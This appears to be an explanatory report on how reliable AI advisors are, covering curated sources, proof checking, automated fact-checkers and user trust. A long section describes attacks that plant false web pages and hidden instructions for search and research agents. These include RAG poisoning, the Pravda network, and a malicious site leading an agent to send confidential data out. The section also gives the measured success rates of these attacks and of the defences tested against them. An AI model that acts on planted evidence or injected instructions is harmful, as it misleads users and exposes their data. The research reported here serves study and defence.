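A general-purpose advisor can't rely on a legal or medical database, so developers have tried broader collections. WikiChat, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2023, answers from Wikipedia. It searches for passages and summarises them. It also has the model write an answer from memory, splits that answer into claims, and keeps only those that Wikipedia supports. It then combines the summaries with the supported claims.

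In simulated conversations, 97.3% of WikiChat's claims were accurate. Its lead over GPT-4 was about 4 points on well-known topics, 39 on obscure ones and 51 on recent ones. But "accurate" meant that Wikipedia supported the claim, and Wikipedia's own claims don't always match their sources. When Skarlinski and colleagues had experts check statements from Wikipedia's articles about human genes, 25% had a citation that didn't support them and another 14% had no citation. For articles that PaperQA2 wrote about the same genes, the figures were 13.5% and 3.5%. Gene articles are specialised, so Wikipedia's popular articles may well be better.

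Google trained its DataGemma models, released in 2024, to query Data Commons, its collection of statistics from census offices, the United Nations and other public bodies. In one version, the model writes a query beside each statistic in its answer, and software puts the Data Commons figure next to the model's own. In Google's test, the retrieved figures were right about 58% of the time, compared with 5% to 17% for the models' own numbers. The agencies' figures were presumably accurate, so most of the errors probably came from matching a question to the wrong statistic. The system found no usable data for roughly three quarters of the test questions. In 2025 Google opened Data Commons to other developers' models through a common standard for tool calls.

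Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, stores over 100 million entries as structured facts that anyone can edit. Few people can write SPARQL, the language used to query it, and models that try often pick the wrong code for an item or relation. In October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland, the German Wikimedia association, launched a service that lets AI systems search Wikidata by meaning. This should make the right entry easier to find, but the service doesn't check what volunteers have written.

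### What curation costs

Curators usually make a collection more reliable by leaving things out. As a result, 62% of Practical Law's answers were incomplete and DataGemma was missing data. OpenScholar excludes papers behind paywalls, which in some fields include much of the important work. A system that answers from memory when its collection has no answer brings back the original problem, unless it tells the reader it has done so.

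Curated collections also take time to update. Asai and colleagues ran their tests in 2024 on a version of the collection that ended in January 2023, though OpenScholar's live searches could partly fill the gap. In law, even a week's delay can matter if a court has just overturned a rule.

Curators make mistakes too, and a test that uses their work as its answer key will count some of an AI's correct answers as errors. Afane and colleagues took their answer key from a survey of state laws that US Department of Labor attorneys spend over six months a year compiling. STARA, one of the AI tools they tested, found business start-up programmes or laws in five states that the attorneys had missed. After the researchers corrected for such omissions, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They rechecked only STARA's apparent errors, so the other tools' scores might also rise if theirs were rechecked.

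Most of the expense of a curated collection is paying people to maintain it. Thomson Reuters has more than 650 lawyers editing Practical Law. By comparison, PaperQA2 wrote a gene article for about $4.50, and the small OpenScholar model answered a question for a third of a cent.

Readers may also skip checking an answer because they trust the name behind it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes filings that a US federal court reviewed in October 2026, whose author admitted copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Afane and colleagues say that most of the earlier cases came from consumer chatbots, so these numbers mainly reflect tools without a legal collection.

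However, errors from a curated tool may be harder to catch. A lawyer who searches for an invented case will quickly find that it doesn't exist, but must read a real case to find that it was cited for the opposite of what the court held. For example, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, but the Court had held the reverse.

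## Which answers can a tool check without trusting a source?

A user can check that 1,241 × 123 is 152,643 by multiplying the numbers again, but has to trust the page that gives the pension age. Several of the tools that a model can call allow checks that don't depend on a source, though each still requires the user to trust something else.

### Calculators, code and databases

Suppose the invented pension office pays 12,000 a year from age 67 and adds 5% for each year someone waits. After three years, the pension is 12,000 × 1.15 = 13,800 if the increases are simple, or 12,000 × 1.05³ = 13,892 if they compound. A calculator gets both results right, but the user still has to trust that the model entered the right numbers and picked the right formula. Only the pension rules can show which formula is right. Gemini's answer about small boats failed in the same way, because it subtracted correctly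 from a total that included one day too many.

Code can handle longer calculations, and anyone can run it again. But a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, and tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A mathematical proof can cover every input. Lean's developers (2026) describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a library for compressing files, in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. But the theorem would also hold if compression and decompression both left every file unchanged, so the proof doesn't show that files get smaller.

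The program that runs may also differ from the program that someone proved correct. SampCert, which Amazon uses to protect people's privacy in statistics, has over 12,000 lines of Lean proof. A separate tool converts the proved code into the code that runs, so users have to trust that tool too.

With a database query, the user has to trust both the entries and the query. If someone asks how many people made late claims last year, a query that counts monthly payments instead of people could count one person twelve times. Rerunning the query can confirm the count, but not that staff entered the claims correctly.

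### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. It says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, has a real part of 1/2. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to check.

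The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement, which certifies both the proof and the formal wording of the hypothesis.

They could do this so quickly because Lean separates writing a proof from checking it. Any person or program can write the proof. The result is a chain of elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. So people have to trust only the kernel and the computer it runs on, not Claude, Alpöge or the software that helped them.

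Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Several of these checkers accepted Alpöge's proof. Two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers read an exported copy of the proof, so they weren't exposed to any malicious code in the original files.

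A proof can also assume what it is supposed to prove. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

But the kernel can't check whether the theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis. It would accept a correct proof of an easier statement with the same name. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a full Lean version of a condition equivalent to the hypothesis, with no gaps in the proof. A reader pointed to a line that the code's own comment called a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, and a proof about a placeholder doesn't establish anything about the real function.

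People therefore have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which are much shorter than the proof. In Alpöge's case, other mathematicians had already written both. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib over a year earlier. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's existing version, so he couldn't have adjusted the wording to suit his proof.

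An advisor can rarely use a check this strong. Programmers could write the pension rules in Lean and prove that a particular person can claim at 67. Someone would still have to confirm that the code matches the law and that the person's work record is right, because Lean's kernel can't check either one.

### Fact-checking one claim at a time

For claims about the world, developers have automated roughly what human fact-checkers do:

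1. Split the answer into single claims. "You can claim at 67, and waiting a year adds 10%" becomes two claims, one right and one wrong.
2. Search for evidence on each claim.
3. Have a model judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

Some systems, such as the pipeline described in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), first choose which claims are worth checking and see whether anyone has already checked them. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) gives each statement a final label of right, wrong or unknown, which separates claims that the evidence contradicts from those for which it found too little evidence.

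*FActScore*, an early method from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), measures the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. They had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people, and paid freelancers to check each claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 72%. When two freelancers checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system wrote them.

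Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. For each of the three systems, their best automatic method came within 2 points of the human score, but no single method was best for all three, and one overestimated ChatGPT's score by 17 points. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall score. When used as a judge, ChatGPT was better at assessing single claims than a small Llama model, but its errors were mostly approvals of unsupported claims. One method built on the Llama model made more balanced errors and often landed closer to the right total. An accurate total is enough for ranking systems, but a reader checking whether a particular sentence is true needs the individual verdicts to be right.

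SAFE (2024) searched Google instead of Wikipedia. It ran several searches for each claim and judged the claim from the short extracts in the results. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested SAFE on claims from deep research reports, and its verdicts matched expert-reviewed labels only 55.9% of the time. Their figures imply that about 60% of the claims were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have done better. SAFE approved only 41% of the supported claims, probably because the evidence was often spread across a document and didn't appear in any one extract.

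Huang and colleagues' own checker reads more of each document, generates follow-up questions and searches again if needed. It was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The GPT-5 version still approved about one in five unsupported claims, as calculated from their figures. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim, or about $230 for a report with 200 claims. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the experts had revised the labels after reading this checker's arguments.

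Working alone on reports in their own fields, the experts judged only 60.8% of a set of hidden test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of weighing AI checkers' arguments. But when an expert and the AI checker had both been wrong about a claim, the expert never corrected the mistake.

### How often the newest checkers are wrong

Judging whether a given document supports a claim should be easier, because the checker doesn't have to find the document first. The public leaderboard LLM-AggreFact tests checkers at this task on 29,320 claims labelled by people. It scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of supported claims a checker approves and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

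In November 2026 the best checkers scored about 79.5%. One of them, which Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe and whose company sells it, combines the verdicts of three models. It approved 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. Suppose an advisor makes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are supported, and the checker performs equally well on them:

| Invented example | Approved | Flagged |
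|---|---|---|
| 950 supported claims | 778 | 172 |
| 50 unsupported claims | 11 | 39 |

The checker lowers the share of unsupported claims from 5% of all the advisor's claims to 1.4% of those it approves. But about four in five of its warnings are false alarms, and that share rises as the advisor makes fewer unsupported claims, so people may learn to ignore the warnings.

Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can suit different uses. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model that returns a verdict and a probability instead of text. On 495 claims, Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, and Jev cost 187 times less. But Jev approved 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14%, a difference that matters more if the checker's job is to stop false statements from reaching patients.

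Models can check political claims much better when people have already checked them. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 models on over 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had rated. Given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances performance across PolitiFact's six ratings, compared with 0.27 without added evidence. This shows that models can find and apply an existing verdict, which is useful when a false claim keeps coming back but doesn't help much with a new one.

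### Checkers that share mistakes

Having a second model check the first catches fewer errors if both models learned the same myth or misread the same kind of sentence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When one model's answers were used to grade others, weaker models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

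Suppose, with invented numbers, that two checkers each miss 20% of false claims. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss

0.20² + ρ × 0.20 × 0.80.

With ρ at 0.56, that comes to 13%, over three times as many.

The 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured it among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models were judging which of two responses was better, so the figure for fact-checking may differ. For a panel of n judges, Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

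n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

One panel had ten judges, made by prompting each of five small open models in two ways. Their average correlation was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to 10 / 2.85 = 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to 3 / 2.12 = 1.4. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 93%, so voting added very little.

A different kind of model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors when grading. The results from do Rosario and Atef are more hopeful, because Jev and Astra disagreed on 15% of claims. But their figures imply that Jev got about 100 claims wrong and that Astra was also wrong on about two-thirds of those. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

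Choosing a second model from another company isn't enough either. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three versions of Gemini. For pairs of a leading model and a small open one, the correlation was only 0.07. But adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones helped only slightly on one set of questions, because the small models were often wrong. A useful second checker has to be accurate and make different errors from the first, which developers can confirm only by testing both on the same examples with trusted answers.

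The evidence has to be independent too. If an advisor and its checker both read the old pension page, they can both answer 65, no matter how different their models are. The checker should run its own search, preferably before it sees the advisor's sources, and count ten pages that copy one press release as a single source. Where a calculator or proof checker can do the job, it is more independent than another language model because it isn't trained on the same text.

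### Forecasts, causes and values

Some advice remains uncertain even if every number and citation in it is right. Suppose someone asks the pension office's advisor whether to claim at 67 or wait until 68. Waiting means giving up 12,000 now for an extra 600 a year, which takes 20 years to make up the difference. Ignoring tax and inflation, waiting pays off only if the person lives past 88. A calculator can check this arithmetic, and a lookup can confirm the rule that waiting a year raises the pension by 5%.

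Whether this person will live to 88 is a forecast. A checker can confirm that the advisor quoted official life tables correctly, but no one can check the outcome yet. If the advisor gives a 30% chance and the person reaches 88, the estimate may still have been reasonable. Researchers can only judge such estimates across many people, by seeing whether about 30% of those given that figure reach 88.

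The person may also have read that people who claim late live longer. A database query could confirm the pattern but couldn't show that waiting causes it, since healthier people may be more willing to wait. To find out whether waiting itself lengthens life, researchers would need an experiment or a good way to compare people in similar health. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can only compare claims with existing research, so it can't settle a causal question that studies haven't answered or disagree about.

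The choice also depends on what the person wants. Someone might reasonably prefer the money at 67, while they can still travel, even if they expect to live past 88. No source or calculation can show that preference to be wrong. In normal use, GauntletScore sensibly lists opinions and forecasts without scoring them. But "you should wait" combines a calculation, a forecast and a value judgement, so a checker could confirm the calculation and the reader might take that as approval of the whole recommendation.

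## Can outsiders plant false sources?

Checking claims against evidence offers little protection if someone has made up the evidence, and lookup makes it easier to plant false evidence. An outsider can change a looked-up answer by publishing a page that the search returns, whereas changing what a model learned in training requires getting text into the training data and waiting for the developer to train a new version. The resulting error can look like the honest mistakes in retrieved passages described earlier, but someone who plants a page can choose which question to target and keep rewriting the page until it works.

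### What an outsider can put on a page

Suppose a firm charges people to fill in a claim form that the invented pension office gives out for free. The firm could publish false content, such as a claim that everyone must apply through a registered agent. It could also put commands to the AI in text that human readers don't see, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

A firm could also write its page to rank well with AI search, which marketers call generative engine optimisation (GEO). Such a page may be entirely true and just include a lot of statistics and expert quotations, which AI systems tend to pick up. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 studies, cites early work in which GEO made content up to 40% more visible in AI answers. The survey describes a continuum from ordinary marketing to fraud. Each company gains by manipulating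 the answers, so its competitors have to do the same, and the answers get worse for everyone.

Hidden instructions can make an AI agent leak data as well as spoil its answers. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a malicious website got an agent to look up confidential company data and send it to the attacker. But false claims are harder to detect than hidden instructions, because software can search a page for commands, while a false claim about registered agents looks like any other sentence.

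### What controlled tests found

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) drew early attention to the problem. With five planted texts per question in a collection of millions, its attack produced the chosen wrong answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) then showed that one planted text per question could be enough. These attackers knew the question and could put text straight into the collection. Outsiders on the open web usually lack these advantages, because a search agent rewrites the question and a search engine decides which pages the agent sees.

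Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, ran a test closer to ordinary web search. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the real search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. The planted pages got their recommendation into 31.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The kind of page also mattered a lot:

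| What the researchers planted | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the AI | 0.3% |
| One source with fake credentials | 14.2% |
| Three sources that seemed to agree | 24.8% |
| Three sources that cited one another | 37.2% |

These models nearly always ignored instructions on a page, but many of them accepted false evidence. The rates apply only when the planted pages have already reached the search results, and getting them there is often the hard part.

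Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, let ten models search a mixture of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones about made-up brands. They kept the false claims the same but varied how well the planted pages seemed to back them up. In some runs, they also warned the model about manipulated pages. Four of the models show the range:

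| Answers recommending a made-up brand | Bare claim | Claim with apparent support | Apparent support, model warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 69.4% | 60.3% |

These rates are higher than Chen and colleagues' partly because even "worth considering" counted as a recommendation. They also cover only the runs in which the model came across the brand.

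Across all ten models, the warning raised the share of runs in which the model found independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. Warned models checked bare claims and apparently well-supported claims equally often, yet they recommended the brand in 28.6% of runs with a bare claim and 38.6% of runs with apparent support. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap. In the two models tested with and without explicit reasoning, reasoning lowered the recommendation rate by 9 to 20 percentage points.

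Deep research systems are also vulnerable because what they read early on affects what they search for next. *FORGE* (2026) describes how a planted document can shape a system's research plan and, through it, the finished report. Luo and colleagues tested a version of this in a small artificial web of product reviews. They planted three pages about an invented measure of quality on which one mediocre product supposedly did best. That product became the top recommendation in 16% of reports when there were plenty of honest pages and in 28% when there were few.

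When the planted pages simply called the product the best, the rates were 0% and 6%. The systems had read those pages in every run but followed the honest pages, which outnumbered them. The honest pages didn't mention the invented measure, so nothing in them contradicted it.

None of the 34 studies in the survey tested a commercial deep research product from start to finish by planting pages, because that could mislead real users. The experiments therefore show which attacks can work and which defences fail, but not how often outsiders succeed in practice.

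### Invented pages that AI search repeated

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, planted a false source by publishing an article on his own website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took 20 minutes to write and that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled.

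The trick was easy partly because Germain had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that practically nobody had searched for the topic. When a Business Insider reporter published a rival page naming herself champion, the AI still named Germain. He thinks this was because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false.

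Companies do the same thing to make money. Germain found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the company had put online. He also cites research in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions relied on a list a company had published ranking itself first. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer-protection report invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it across the web. Bi and colleagues recount that several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices.

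### The Pravda network and data voids

The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites publish nothing original and collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read the sites, and one gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. State-owned outlets that identify themselves openly raise a different question, about who decides which sources count.

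NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated them 33% of the time, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025). The researchers also counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and quoted a Moscow-based propagandist who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

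Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots, only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. They attribute the links mainly to data voids, which are questions that few reliable pages cover, so a search returns whatever pages exist.

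Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams chose their questions. NewsGuard started with 15 false stories that the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues object that it didn't publish all its questions, that it used obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and that it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They reused five of NewsGuard's questions, including one about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. According to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), that one produced no Pravda links. They added five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories and three about claims that major news outlets had already debunked:

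| Questions | Answers | Answers linking to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 on details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| 3 on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

If the network had trained the chatbots to prefer its version of events, links should also have appeared in the last row. Their absence is reasonable evidence for data voids, but it rests on three questions, and nearly all the links came from Copilot. Neither team's main figure measures how often ordinary users see Russian disinformation, because 10 of the 13 questions in the smaller study were also narrow.

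Pravda links can mislead people even when the answer doesn't endorse the site's claim. Four of the 34 answers with these links used them to support a falsehood. Of the other 30, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented its story as one side of "conflicting reports".

Data voids and deliberate planting can occur together, because a planted page has the best chance of being picked up in a void. Germain's contest was a void that he filled himself, and Luo and colleagues' invented measure did better when there were fewer honest pages. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media cover the topic. But a network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025)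 cites research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting voids on purpose. Lawfare, which covers law and security, describes a third route, in which a false story spreads across so many fringe sites that AI systems pick it up by accident.

A topic can also be a void in one language and well covered in another. In a separate audit, NewsGuard found that chatbots spread pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

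### When AI answers become sources

False pages can also multiply without anyone intending it. Luo and colleagues describe a loop in which someone publishes an AI-written report and another AI system later uses it as a source. They don't measure how common this is, which would be hard because web pages rarely show which sentences an AI wrote.

Suppose a museum's website gives the wrong opening year, and three travel sites publish AI-written guides based on it. The museum then corrects its page. A search now returns one right page and three wrong ones, and nothing on the wrong pages shows that they came from the museum's old mistake. An advisor that goes with the majority will repeat the error, and someone may publish its answer as a fifth page.

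How quickly this gets worse depends on how many pages AI systems write and on whether search software favours those pages. Suppose AI wrote 30% of the pages on a topic, and search is twice as likely to return one of them as a page written by a person. AI-written pages would then make up

0.30 × 2 / (0.30 × 2 + 0.70) = 0.46,

or 46% of the results. (Both numbers are invented.) Even a moderate preference could therefore make AI text much more common in an advisor's prompt than on the web as a whole.

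### Why ten copies are not ten confirmations

Suppose someone asks whether a supplement worked in a clinical trial, and before any search the chance that it did is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a website would report success 80% of the time if the supplement worked and 20% of the time if it didn't. Each independent report of success then multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.

| Invented example | Odds that it worked | Chance |
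|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| One report and nine copies of it | 4 to 9 | 31% |

The copies add no evidence because the other sites would have copied the report whether or not it was true. An advisor that mistook them for independent reports would multiply the odds by 4 ten times and get over 116,000 to 1.

Chen and colleagues looked for this mistake in Gemini 3 Flash. Adding copies of the same planted source made almost no difference. But the attack succeeded 39%, 55% and 77% of the time when they planted one, two and three different-looking sources, respectively, that supported the same claim. The model discounted repetition but treated pages as independent if they looked different. The comparison isn't exact, because the repeated source was a fake institution and the others were a mixture. The Pravda network's 150 sites are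 a real case of many pages with few origins, whatever its operators intend.

### Defences and what they cost

Luo and colleagues tried four defences against their invented measure of quality. These are the combined results for two of their three models:

| Defence | Planted product chosen | Right product chosen despite the attack | Right product chosen with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
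| Remove pages with hidden instructions | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Keep later searches close to the question | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Tell the model to cross-check sources | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Flag ideas that come from a single site | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

The filter for hidden instructions had worked well against pages that contained them, but these pages had none. The filter also increased the amount of text the models had to process by 69%. Telling the model to cross-check more than halved the attack's success, mostly by making the model less willing to choose anything. With no attack, a model told to cross-check declined to name a top product in 12.5% of runs. On the third model, Kimi-K3, cross-checking lowered the attack's success from 30% to zero, though in only 20 runs. Flagging ideas found on only one site did no harm, but it lowered the attack's success only from 18.8%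 to 17.5% when the researchers planted the idea on a second site.

Other tests of cautionary prompts also found partial protection. Chen and colleagues' prompt lowered the attack's success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. *SafeSearch* (2025), which used 300 test cases, found that reminders offered limited protection. In Bi and colleagues' test, the warning made models process about 25% more text on average, and all ten models gave slightly less useful answers.

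An advisor can also give more weight to sources with a good reputation. That would have stopped Germain's page, but it doesn't help when outsiders can write on a reputable site. Luo and colleagues describe an attack that changed about 13 words on a forum page that research systems already read often. Afterwards, 38% to 51% of the systems' reports cited the page. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts. Relying on reputation also shuts out new sites and much of the first-hand experience people share on forums.

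A curated list goes further by including only approved sources. An outsider then has to get past an editor, which is much harder than publishing a page. But curation also leads to more incomplete answers, as with Practical Law.

With signed provenance, a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a page so that software can confirm who published it and that nobody has changed it since. Luo and colleagues suggest including such records in research reports, along with each source's edit history. These records could expose a forged government page or a quiet edit. But publishers can also sign false pages, as Germain could have done with his hot dog article. If an advisor ignored unsigned pages before most honest publishers had adopted signatures, it would lose much of the web.

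Requiring independent confirmation prevents copies of one source from counting as separate evidence, provided the software can tell which sources are independent. It suits claims that several people could have observed or tested, but works badly for facts with only one proper source. On the day the pension office changes a rule, its own page may be the only correct one, and an advisor that waits for a second source will keep giving the old rule.

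An advisor can abstain when the evidence is thin, which would have been the right response to the hot dog question. But a model that is hard to fool may also reject things that are real. Without planting any pages, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent. It answered none of them usefully, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When the researchers planted pages about an add-on that didn't exist, Claude refused all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the add-on all ten times and gave the command to install it.

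## Do people trust these answers when they should?

People who consult an AI advisor can make the mistake of accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Researchers call avoiding both "appropriate reliance."

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate doubt |

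Most experiments count every accepted wrong answer as overreliance, because it's hard to tell whether the person could have noticed the error.

An average trust score mixes all four cells together. Suppose the pension office's advisor answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and two groups of pensioners each accept 90 of its answers:

| Invented figures | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
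|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners who reject answers at random | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Pensioners who check doubtful answers | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The pensioners who don't check the advisor's answers come away with nine false beliefs about their pensions, and those who do come away with two. Both groups might still give the advisor the same score in a survey. Wrong answers are rare here, so accepting them hardly affects the average, even though they could cost people money.

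### What people tell surveys

The *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, covers nine countries. Pollsters questioned 18,921 people between mid-August and late September, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). Half of them chose to use generative AI at least once a week, but only 8% used it for news. Many others see AI answers without asking for them, since 57% had seen AI in a search engine in the previous week.

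Weekly use of AI has grown quickly in the six countries with earlier figures, from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 (Reuters Institute, *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, 2025) and 51% now. The share who use AI to look for information rose from 24% to 38% in the last year.

Among those who use AI for news, 72% say they trust the answers they get. A larger Reuters Institute survey from earlier in 2026 found much less trust, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Only 20% of its respondents trusted news from chatbots. The figure was 44% among people who used chatbots for news and 17% among everyone else. About 10% of respondents were users, so

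0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 19.7%,

which means that the 20% mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't get news this way. The two surveys also covered different countries and seem to have asked about trust in different ways, which may explain why users' trust was 72% in one and 44% in the other.

Users may trust chatbots more because they have had good experiences with them, or they may have started using them because they already trusted them. Neither survey can separate these explanations or show whether people trusted the right answers. In the EBU's 2025 test, 20% of news answers had serious accuracy problems, so someone who believed every answer would have been misled fairly often. Rejecting every answer would also have meant rejecting a lot of accurate news. To find out whether people trust the right answers, researchers need experiments in which they know which answers are wrong.

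### Links raise trust, including broken ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how the presentation of an answer affects trust. Their 4,927 participants roughly matched the US adult population, though only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults. All participants read the same answers, copied from Google's AI Overviews in January 2024, to nine questions on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Li and Aral varied only what appeared around the answers.

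Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, from 1 to 7, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings. These are the differences from a plain answer labelled as AI:

| Change to the plain AI answer | Effect on the trust rating |
|---|---|
| Add links to sources | +0.09 |
| Colour statements by how well web pages support them | −0.16 |
| Explain how AI search works | −0.01 (could be chance) |
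| Say what share of users found the answer helpful | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Present the text as an ordinary search result | +0.04 (could be chance, by a stricter test) |

Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a point, a real but small effect. Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Ratings fell by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance.

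This is good evidence that people don't react much to a broken link, because the data are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.05 points. The evidence on irrelevant pages is much weaker. Only two questions tested them, and the true fall could have been as large as 0.14 points, which would more than cancel the benefit of having links.

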